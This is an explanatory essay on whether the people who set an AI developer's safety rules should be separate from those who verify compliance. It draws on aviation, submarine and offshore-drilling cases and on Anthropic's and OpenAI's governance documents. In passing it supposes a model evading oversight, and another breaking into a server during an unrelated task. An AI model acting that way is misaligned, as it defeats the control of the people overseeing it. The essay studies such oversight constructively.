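# Separating safety policy-setting from compliance verification at AI developers

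## Setting, applying and checking a developer's safety rules

A safety framework is a published policy in which a frontier AI developer states how it will manage the most severe risks from its models. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems. They give their frameworks different titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

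Most frameworks work through conditional promises. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model comes close to having that capability, the developer promises to tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and limit what users can get the model to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions under which the company would halt development.

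Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices largely by learning from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doubt that AI developers can rely on the same method, because some harms could be irreversible or global and dangerous capabilities may arrive before the safeguards do. A safety framework lets a company decide in advance how to respond, ideally before a launch date depends on it. Outsiders can also compare the company's later decisions with the framework's text.

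Frameworks began as voluntary documents. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company published one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies by then, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined the agreement later, and by December 2025 twelve had published frameworks. Nothing forced the rest to do so, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

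Part of this is now law. California became the first US state with a statute specific to frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance. If it breaks its framework, only the Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues explain that in the European Union, a developer can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, whose signatories supply a framework to the EU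 AI Office.

The California act largely leaves companies to write their own safety rules and check their own compliance. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to undergo annual third-party compliance audits from 2030. The enacted text drops that requirement and obliges large developers only to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards.

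### Four functions

Turning a safety framework into a safer model involves four functions: setting a rule, applying it, verifying compliance and remedying a breach. To see how they differ, suppose a framework prohibits internal use of any model above a stated cyber capability until its safeguards pass a named test. California already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

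Somebody first has to decide how much cyber capability is too much, which measurement settles that, what score the safeguards must reach, and whether "internal use" includes researchers who run the model only to study it. Policy-setting covers all these decisions, and it continues after publication because somebody also has to interpret the rule in unforeseen cases, amend it, and grant exceptions.

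The people who build and run the model apply the rule. They measure its cyber capability, keep colleagues away from it if the result is too high, build the safeguards, run the test and then allow access. Every step takes judgement. For example, a team that puts little effort into drawing out a model's abilities will underestimate them, and METR found commitments to thorough elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

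Compliance verification means gathering evidence on whether staff followed the rule and reporting the result to someone who can act on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Here a verifier would compare the access logs with the date of the test, check that the safeguards now running are the version that passed, and ask staff whether anybody had reached the model by another route. The result is partly for people inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes an information gap between those who implement a framework and almost everyone else, including senior management and the board.

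Suppose the logs show that forty engineers used the model for nine days before the test. Someone must then choose a remedy, which could include withdrawing access, finishing the test, looking for harm done during the nine days, informing the board or the authorities, and perhaps fixing the rule. Homewood and colleagues treat the consequences of noncompliance as a design choice. A company might delay nothing, or it might hold back certain development and deployment steps until it complies in a few key areas, or in every area.

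One person can easily perform two of these functions, especially where few people understand the test. The table shows what such a person could do with the invented rule.

| Functions in the same hands | What that person could do | What everyone else would see |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and applying | Run the test, watch the safeguards fail, and lower the pass mark | Safeguards that passed |
| Setting and verifying | Find the nine days of early use and decide that they were "research", which the rule does not cover | A clean compliance report |
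| Applying and verifying | Vouch for a test that he or she ran on an older version of the safeguards | A signed test record |
| Verifying and remedying | Withdraw the engineers' access quietly and record no breach | A rule that nobody ever broke |

All of this can happen without bad faith. The person who wrote the rule may sincerely recall that "internal use" never meant research, and the engineer may think the difference between the two versions is trivial. Auditors call the underlying problem self-review, in which people judge work they designed, approved or carried out.

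Publication helps with some rows of the table more than others. If the framework states the pass mark, California's requirement to publish material changes would probably reveal that a developer had lowered it. But a developer could interpret the framework leniently without changing its text, and so without publishing anything. Vague wording makes this easier. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. They add that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under the California act.

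### Adherence and adequacy

A clean compliance record, even an honest one, shows only adherence, meaning that people did what the rule required. The rule could still be inadequate, meaning that risk is unacceptably high even when everyone follows it.

Suppose the named test consists of fifty requests for known malicious code, and the safeguards pass if the model refuses at least forty-eight. The company complies perfectly by testing every model, keeping all staff from using it until the result arrives, and keeping complete logs. But engineers who use the model internally give it long tasks and access to the company's own systems. A model that refuses to write a virus on request might still break into a server while doing another task. The test doesn't measure that risk, so a verifier could truthfully report full compliance a week before a serious incident.

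A developer can also break its own rules with almost no risk. For example, an engineer might open the model an hour before the last test result comes in, on a machine without a network connection. Someone who verifies compliance still has to report that breach.

Homewood and colleagues accordingly separate compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether a framework and the way the company implements it are sufficient given the risks. Brundage and colleagues stress that checking compliance with a trivial claim reveals little. An auditor could confirm "we thought about safety before deploying this system", for example, without learning much. They want auditors to measure companies against laws and good industry practice as well as the companies' own policies, and they describe auditing as independent of standard-setting. In practice, the two may be harder to separate than this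 suggests. An auditor who calls the fifty-request test inadequate will usually have a better test in mind, and if the company adopts it, the auditor will be checking compliance with their own proposal the next year.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, using a specific metric of bias. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on what people mean by an audit, Bogen credits the law with producing results that can be compared between organisations. She also considers it poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination, and reports much debate over whether the chosen metrics are informative.

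Most of the evidence on whether AI developers' safety frameworks are adequate comes from assessing the documents. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. The researchers acknowledge that a benchmark from industries with decades of practice is demanding for such a young field. The scores also reflect what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

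Their finding about vagueness also matters for checking adherence, because many commitments are worded so loosely that an outsider cannot determine whether the company kept them. If the invented rule required only "appropriate safeguards before extensive internal use", a verifier could not judge compliance from the access logs without first deciding what the rule meant, which would in effect be writing it.

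### Independence, objectivity and the three kinds of check

A checker's place in an organisation is a separate matter from its freedom from bias. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for tests, inspections and audits, defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. It defines impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which can be understood as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest.

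Someone can have either quality without the other. An internal auditor may report to the board, so that no manager can order her to drop a finding, and still own shares that will rise if the model launches on time. A tester on the cyber team may be honest even though a manager who wants the launch decides on his promotion. Reporting lines are fairly easy to establish from an organisation chart. It is much harder to establish what a checker would like to find, and outsiders mostly have to infer it from pay, shareholdings and past work.

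The company as a whole also has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues say this is because a developer pursues capability, speed and market position while deciding when its own systems are too risky to release. Having an internal auditor answer only to the board doesn't remove this conflict, because the auditor still works for the company.

An ISO/IEC standard classifies checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the organisation examines itself or its own product. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer, or from a body that represents users. The standard gives regulators who protect consumers as one example. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works on the developer's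 behalf and under its control.

Under the invented rule, the developer's internal auditors perform a first-party check when they inspect the access logs. A bank that inspects the same logs before it buys the model performs a second-party check. An outside assessor whom the developer pays but cannot direct could perform a third-party check, although the fee raises some doubt about the assessor's objectivity. Writers on AI tend to use "third-party" more loosely, for almost any outsider. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, count tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States as third-party.

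These labels don't cover access to information, which often falls as independence rises. The team that built the safeguards can see nearly everything, while outsiders, who have the least reason to take that team's word, often see much less. Bogen places assessments on two axes, scope and independence. She says an internal audit team can be moderately independent, and she puts outside contractors who face limits on what they may share and when in the same range. The most independent assessors have no contract with the company and are sometimes adversarial. They can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, but they may lack the technical details they need or a way to tell whether the data they receive are accurate.

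### Two questions of design

Anyone designing such an arrangement faces two questions. The first is whether the body that sets, interprets and amends a developer's safety rules should be separate from the body that verifies compliance. The second is how verifiers inside the company should relate to verifiers outside it, including whose evidence an outsider can accept, who sees which records, and to whom each verifier reports. A company could settle either question and leave the other open. It could split rule-setting and verification between two departments but admit no outside verifier, or it could hire an outside reviewer who relies on the team that wrote the rules for every interpretation of them.

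## Arguments for and against separating the rule-setter from the checker

The case for separating policy-setting from compliance verification rests on four claims. People who write a rule tend to resolve its ambiguities in their own favour. Staff who have to trade safety against speed are likely to make the same trade when they check compliance. Directors need information that managers haven't filtered. Outsiders discount what a company reports about itself. All four claims are plausible, but each faces a serious objection, and these objections affect where in an organisation the two roles should be separated.

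AI developers' safety frameworks date only from 2023, so there is more evidence on these arguments from older industries. On 1 February 2003, the US space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributed the accident to NASA's culture and structure as much as to the foam. One office, the Space Shuttle Program, controlled the schedule, budget, safety, technical requirements and all waivers (permissions to fly without meeting a requirement).

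### Ambiguous rules

The person who wrote the hypothetical cyber rule has a stake in whether "internal use" covers research. If it does, either she drafted the rule badly or her colleagues broke it, and she may have to tell them so. She can avoid both problems by reading the term narrowly enough to exclude research.

Over 22 years, NASA's managers drifted into a lenient reading of its safety rules and came to class foam strikes as a maintenance matter rather than a threat to the crew. Their problem-tracking database included only strikes that somebody had declared "in-flight anomalies", so the choice of label also determined what the records showed. NASA had also granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items it listed as able to destroy the shuttle and its crew if they failed. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

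The investigators wanted a body outside the programme to control the requirements, grant every waiver and decide what counted as an anomaly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one of them, Stephen Turcotte, said in Warwick's report for *Flightglobal*.

An argument against separation is that the people who write a rule know what it is for. A checker without that knowledge may report an engineer for opening a model an hour early on a disconnected machine, but overlook a test that measured the wrong thing. NASA had separate safety staff before the Columbia accident, and many of them lacked the knowledge they needed. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they could either rubber-stamp the engineers' analyses or argue in committee against people who almost always had more information. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that the board's chairman, Harold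 Gehman, told Congress the safety organisation was "on paper, perfect" but had little support. NASA responded in part by setting up an Engineering and Safety Center with the staff to do its own testing and analysis (NASA, 2004).

Separation takes skilled evaluators, who are scarce, away from testing. A developer with ten good evaluators that moves three into a checking unit has seven left to run the tests. If it moves none, the checking unit may be unable to tell a thorough test from a poor one. Separation can also slow learning. Engineers who find a test unworkable can fix it within days if they set the rule themselves, but otherwise they have to persuade another department.

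A developer can keep most of the knowledge of the rule's author without letting her decide the case by having her write down what "internal use" means before anybody pulls the access logs. The verifier would then apply her definition and report any instance where it seemed strained. This doesn't settle whose view prevails if they disagree, but it stops the author from choosing an interpretation after seeing whom it would embarrass.

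### Safety against speed

Managers who run a programme have to weigh cost and schedule when they make safety decisions. If they also check compliance, they may let cost and schedule influence their findings. For example, a manager who accepted a thin safety margin to meet a launch date is badly placed to report that the margin was too thin.

At NASA's Johnson Space Center, one division chief advised the Shuttle Program's manager on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review on behalf of headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that this left him to independently assess his own activities. Programmes also paid for safety services from their own budgets, so the safety experts depended for funding on the programmes they oversaw. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had criticised this kind of funding in 1990, but NASA still hadn't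 centralised it in 2003.

During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of where foam had hit the shuttle. Managers refused, and the engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger, without the pictures that might have shown it. The investigators thought that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since someone should have to show that a risky operation is safe.

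Critics have raised the same worry about AI developers. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), one commenter objected that the chief executive would decide on deployment while being "hugely incentivized" to deploy. Another participant replied that the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model fell short of a dangerous capability. That power is narrower, but a person who probably wants to launch the model would still judge the argument for launching it.

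One objection to separation is that the people who build a system may take less care if somebody else checks their work, while the checkers assume that the builders were careful. NASA had many safety offices with overlapping duties, and no single office was responsible for assessing the risk to the shuttle as a whole. Drawing on normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems fail in ways nobody foresees, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also warned that extra layers of protection add complexity.

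The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, leaves primary responsibility for safety with the people who do the work. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that workers sign for each job and that the programme managers who control cost and schedule remain accountable for meeting the safety requirements, even though a separate office audits them. An AI developer could similarly require the head of a model's launch to personally certify compliance, whatever the verifier later finds.

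Checks also take time. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, favours internal audit but concedes that it adds friction. The amount of friction depends partly on whether the checker can stop a launch. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety body hold one of three "keys" to every shuttle launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent body needs the authority to halt preparations.

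A veto over launches makes a checker harder to ignore, but it also creates a conflict of interest. A checker who approved a launch has a stake in its being judged safe, and would be reviewing their own decision if the company later asked them what went wrong. A checker who only reports to someone with the power to stop the launch avoids that conflict. This arrangement fails if that person ignores the findings, so the choice between a veto and a report depends on how much the company trusts that person to act on them.

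### What directors and outsiders learn

Information gets lost as it moves up an organisation. The first briefing on the damage to Columbia took forty minutes, even after staff had cut it to fit the schedule, and it reached the Mission Management Team as a three-minute item. Engineers estimated that the piece of foam was 640 times larger than the objects their damage model was based on (the true figure was about 400), but this crucial estimate appeared only at the bottom of one slide. E-mails from worried engineers never reached the management team. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, rank and distance separated these engineers from the people making the decision.

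A verifier who reports directly to the board can give directors information that hasn't passed through managers. Schuett argues that an internal audit team could give a board a more accurate picture of the level of risk. But auditors write summaries too, and directors without technical training may rely on those as heavily as they did on the managers' summaries. A second channel helps most when it includes something the first left out, such as the views of staff who disagreed. Sullivan explained that before a Navy official certifies a submarine for sea trials, the review must cover any dissenting opinions and how they were resolved.

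Outsiders can't easily tell an honest company from one that has fooled itself. In its first briefings, NASA told the investigators that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of trouble. The investigators found that this wasn't true only because they had the power to interview staff and read internal e-mail. Someone reading a developer's own compliance report usually can't do either.

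This last argument supports an outside verifier far more than an internal one. A company that moves verification to another department may well give its directors better information, but a sceptical outsider has little reason to believe one department more than another. Even an outside verifier's report persuades only readers who think the verifier is free to publish bad news, which depends partly on who pays for the work.

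Outside verifiers may also limit themselves to what is easy to check. It is much easier to confirm that a company held a meeting than to judge whether the meeting reached the right conclusion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to commissioning a third-party review about once a year that covers procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic provides separately for outside experts to examine its reasoning about risk, but a hurried reader could still mistake the procedural review for a judgement on safety.

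A verifier who checks only whether procedures were followed can miss dangerous omissions. At the readiness review for the space shuttle Columbia's final flight, nobody mentioned that foam had struck a booster rocket two missions earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this omission dulled the whole programme's sense of risk, but conceded that it may not have broken any of NASA's procedures, so such a verifier might have passed the review.

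Verifiers who don't set the rules can still report that a rule misses a risk, as happened in the test of fifty requests for malicious code. If they leave the rule-setter to design the fix, they won't end up checking compliance with their own proposal.

### Who checks the checker

If rule-setters need a separate checker, the checker presumably needs one too, and so on without end. In practice, the chain stops at some body that both approves the rules and receives the findings, which at Anthropic is the board of directors. Under Anthropic's current policy, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board also receives quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance.

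Directors who approved a weak rule have some reason to play down a finding that exposes it, which limits what separation can achieve. Separation still helps, because directors are better placed when they hear about a breach from people who had no part in writing the rule than when they hear about it from the rule's author. They may still suppress the finding, but they would be doing so knowingly.

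A finding is harder to suppress when it goes to a second recipient. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to report to Congress every year on how it was carrying out the reforms, so that the agency would not be the only judge of its own progress. Congress was not neutral, since it set NASA's budget and had its own ambitions for the shuttle. No recipient is entirely free of interests, but two recipients with different interests are less likely to both want to suppress the same finding. After two or three such recipients, another probably adds more delay than protection.

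### Anthropic's review of itself in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic published its first review of how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version relies on risk reports that it publishes every three to six months. The 2024 review is still a useful case because Anthropic described its own lapses in some detail and changed the rules in the same announcement.

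The policy had required evaluations of dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic's latest round finished three days late. On a page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists three more shortfalls:

- It had replaced some placeholder tests of a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
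- In one domain, the evaluations were not built to establish a safety margin that the policy described as a sixfold "scaling buffer".

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months and clarified how to count it. Its lessons included the need for more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

To its credit, Anthropic disclosed lapses that outsiders were unlikely to discover. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company explained that staff had used the extra days to improve the evaluations, and a good test three days late is worth more than a poor one on time. If the deadline was causing rushed work, the rule was faulty, and the people who ran the tests were the most likely to know. A separate checker would have found the late finish from the dates alone, but only someone who understood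 how to test a model could have found that the evaluations lacked some techniques.

A critic would point out that the same company, and perhaps many of the same people, wrote the rule, applied it, found the breach, judged how serious it was and chose the remedy. Anthropic did not say in the announcement who had carried out the review, but it listed a single team as responsible for "policy drafting, assurance, and cross-company execution". For the previous year, the officer in charge of the policy had also been the chief technology officer.

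The remedy also went much further than the breach required. A two-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay, but the new interval allowed three more months between evaluations. Anthropic said longer intervals would prevent rushed testing, which a short grace period might not have done. That may be right, but the company published no comparison of the two options, and outsiders can't tell whether anybody argued for the smaller change.

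The judgement of minimal risk deserves more scrutiny than the three days. Anthropic based it partly on evaluations that still showed its models well short of the dangerous thresholds. Yet some of those evaluations lacked techniques that could have raised the models' scores, so the company was relying partly on flawed tests to show that the flaws didn't matter. This reasoning can still hold if the models fell so far short that better technique could not have closed the gap. Anthropic believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but an independent verifier would have asked to see how wide the gap was.

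Separation would probably have changed the order of events more than the result. A verifier would have reported the late finish and the weak tests to the board and judged how serious each was. The policy team would then have proposed a longer interval, and the directors could have read the proposal alongside the verifier's report. They might well have approved six months anyway. Nothing in the public record shows that the delay caused harm or that six months was too long.

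### Three places to cut

"Separation" can refer to at least three different divisions, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

- **Operator from rule-setter.** The people who build and launch the system don't decide what the safety rules require or who may have an exception.
- **Rule-setter from verifier.** The people who write and interpret the rules don't gather the evidence on whether others followed them.
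- **Verifier from accident investigator.** The people who certified that all was well don't lead the inquiry when something goes wrong.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended separating the shuttle's operator from its rule-setter. Its proposed Technical Engineering Authority would write the shuttle's technical standards and grant all waivers. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. But the authority would also "independently verify launch readiness". The board meant independence from the shuttle programme, since the authority would be verifying readiness against standards it had written itself. The board also wanted a second body, NASA's safety office, to have its own budget and direct authority over the programme's safety staff, but it saw no need to keep the people who wrote the requirements out of launch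 checks.

A task group that later assessed NASA's return to flight approved of the change. According to a report on SpaceRef, it noted that NASA had moved technical requirements out of the programme's direct control and into the Chief Engineer's office. The group was judging the new structure, and the flights that followed are weak evidence of its effects. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011, but even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe missions in a row was about two in three.

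The Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which the investigators took as a model, comes closer to separating the rule-setter from the verifier. Sullivan described three organisationally independent parts: programme managers, a technical authority with the final word on requirements and waivers, and a safety office that audits compliance. The separation is incomplete because the safety office also manages SUBSAFE and is the main contact for questions about its policy and requirements, although it can't overrule the technical authority on what the rules require.

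The Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when the SUBSAFE programme began. In the following forty years it lost one, the USS Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The separate safety office cannot explain all of this improvement, because the Navy did not establish it as an independent organisation until 1985 and had lost no certified submarine in the 22 years before that. The programme had carried out audits since 1963 and had also introduced stricter design rules, better records and annual training.

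The office's early findings are better evidence. Its audits turned up discrepancies, and together with a panel of senior reviewers it found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements. The same gradual slide into lenient interpretation happened at NASA. In the Navy's case, auditors outside the technical authority helped to catch it. But the Navy already suspected a problem when it set up the office, so the case can't show that a separate auditor would have noticed without prompting.

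The US Air Force goes further and has an outside organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, verify that its rockets are ready to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for these launches, against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The comparison supports using a verifier free of the operator's schedule, but it doesn't account for differences in the rockets, their payloads and how much customers would pay for reliability. In testimony to Congress reported by SpaceNews, Ray Johnson of the Aerospace Corporation stressed balancing independence with collaboration. His staff were separate from the programmes they oversaw but worked closely with the Air Force office in charge.

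#### The Minerals Management Service

Until 2010 a single agency in the US Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue, wrote the safety rules for offshore drilling and inspected the rigs. On 20 April that year an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and caused one of the largest oil spills in history. A month later the Interior Secretary ordered the agency split into three separate bodies, responsible for leasing, revenue collection and safety enforcement.

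The agency didn't operate rigs, but it had a financial interest in drilling. Breaking it up was therefore similar to separating the operator from the rule-setter, because it took the safety rules away from officials whose success depended on production. It left rule-setting and verification together, since the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement both writes safety regulations and inspects for compliance with them.

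The case also doesn't show that the conflict of interest caused the disaster. The presidential commission that investigated the spill also criticised the agency's shortage of money and technical expertise, and reorganising an agency provides neither. An AI developer could repeat the mistake by giving responsibility for its safety rules to a new department whose staff can't assess a model.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

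Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards for aircraft in the United States, but it delegates much of the work of checking designs against those standards to employees of the manufacturer, whom it authorises to act on its behalf.

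The FAA, which set the rules, was formally separate from Boeing, and Boeing employees did much of the checking on its behalf. The arrangement was weak because those employees' careers depended on a company that was racing a competitor. Official reviews after the crashes found that the FAA had not adequately understood how the software worked in its final form.

The case supports separating verifiers from operators, which any useful division between rule-setter and verifier must do. A developer would fail to do this if its board wrote the safety rules but its launch team verified compliance. But the crashes don't show that delegation is always unsafe. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer, and it lacked the staff to do all the work itself. When Congress reformed the system in 2020, it kept delegation but tightened the FAA's control over the manufacturers'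 representatives.

#### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the inquiry when a US airliner crashes, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the manufacturer. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and at first attached it to the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In 1974 Congress passed a law to make the NTSB fully independent, reasoning that an investigator may have to criticise the department's own agencies.

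The separation of the NTSB from the FAA is the clearest example of separating the verifier from the accident investigator. After a crash, investigators have to examine the decision to certify the aircraft as safe. If the officials who made that decision investigated the crash, they would be reviewing their own work. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA change how it evaluates manufacturers' assumptions about pilots' reactions, after finding that Boeing's assumptions did not match what the crews of the two crashed 737 MAX aircraft had faced. The NTSB can't order such changes. The Department of Transportation has to respond to its recommendations but may decline to follow them, so the authority to set rules stays with the FAA.

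No one can say how much of aviation's safety record is due to the NTSB's independence, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same years. Everybody also knows when an airliner has crashed, whereas an investigator of AI developers would often not know that there was anything to investigate. An AI system that broke into another company's servers might prompt a similar inquiry, but the forty engineers' use of a model nine days early would not, unless a verifier had already found it in the access logs.

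## Who sets and who checks the rules at AI developers

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who administer the safety rules day to day also do much of the work of checking whether colleagues follow them. Each company has a board above these people, but the boards have different powers and are told about different matters.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns most of the duties to one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union and gives company lawyers a larger role.

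| | Anthropic | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposes changes** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No proposer named; the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals | The Safety Advisory Group, leadership or any of five named officials |
| **Decides on changes** | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive or a delegate | Legal department determines which changes are required; two boards oversee material ones |
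| **Applies the rules** | Staff experts assess risk; chief executive and officer decide | Staff test models; the group advises; chief executive or a delegate decides | As in the Preparedness Framework |
| **Checks compliance** | Unnamed internal reviewers; an outside reviewer about once a year, on procedures | Safety Advisory Group, with the head of the safety organisation | Legal and compliance reviews; a yearly assessment |
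| **Can override** | Board and Trust must approve some Risk Reports | Board can reverse a decision | As in the Preparedness Framework |
| **Hears of breaches** | Officer or another executive; a director if the report concerns the officer; the board every quarter | No recipient named; staff use a general policy for raising concerns | Authorities, for incidents that the law makes reportable |

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

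Anthropic lists six duties for the officer: proposing updates to the policy, interpreting it, approving decisions to develop or deploy a model, overseeing how staff carry out the policy, reviewing major contracts for consistency with it, and handling reports of possible breaches. One person therefore helps set the rules, apply them, verify compliance and remedy breaches.

If the forty engineers who used a model nine days early had worked at Anthropic, the officer would have overseen the arrangements that allowed it. The same officer could then receive the report, decide whether "internal use" covers research, and choose the remedy. Ruling against the engineers might also mean admitting to having supervised them badly.

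Such an official can be useful in practice, because staff who don't know whether research counts as internal use have somebody to ask, and that person is also responsible for getting them the resources to comply. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, names Jared Kaplan as the officer in its analysis of Anthropic's reporting policy. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the post in 2024 while serving as its chief science officer. Someone with that background has the technical knowledge that many of NASA's safety staff lacked, but also reasons to want the company's research to move quickly.

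The officer and the chief executive make the largest decisions together. Staff experts draft each Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of Anthropic's models and the safeguards against them, and colleagues then look for weaknesses in it. The two executives decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The feedback lets directors see what staff objected to.

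Usually, the directors and trustees learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They have to approve the Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Any developer in a crowded field can make that argument, so it makes sense to require approval from people less involved in the launch. But the policy doesn't assign anyone to judge how heavily a case relies on the argument. The two executives could present the same decision as resting mainly on Anthropic's own safeguards, and then they would only have to notify the board.

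### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Staff at Anthropic can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, the officer and an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The second executive is of limited help to an engineer who doesn't trust the officer. Anthropic names nobody else whose job is to interpret the policy, so the officer would probably still decide whether research counts as internal use, no matter who opened the report. The engineer could take the question to a director by complaining that the officer had read the rule too leniently, but accusing a senior executive is much harder than reporting the dates in an access log.

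The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the people who report, but it doesn't say who will investigate. The policy has no special arrangement for reports about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports alongside the officer.

The quarterly updates to the board must include reports that the company found to be unsubstantiated, so nobody can keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. How much the directors learn depends on how detailed the updates are. They could not tell from an entry that reads "one report, unsubstantiated" that the company had read "internal use" narrowly. The company has to notify the board promptly only if it decides that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Anthropic made a similar judgement about its own lapses in 2024.

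AIWI notes that Anthropic's reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to separate rules. The reporting policy also seems to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations, who might notice things that employees take for granted. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised version that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations before deciding whether to accuse anyone.

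Employees also check Risk Reports informally, because they can compare them with what they see at work. Anthropic used to require that all staff with regular security clearance receive the unredacted reports. Since July 2026 it has promised the full text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest, explaining that some information had become too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. Two hundred is still a large number of readers for a confidential document, but none of them has the job of checking it.

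### Commitments that are harder to check

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) changed what a verifier would have to look for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy required safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time.

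Anthropic came to see fixed lists of safeguards as too rigid, so for future models it now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about risk. It declines to promise that it will meet that standard whatever its competitors do. A verifier can check whether a listed safeguard is present, but has to judge whether an argument is good, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made that judgement.

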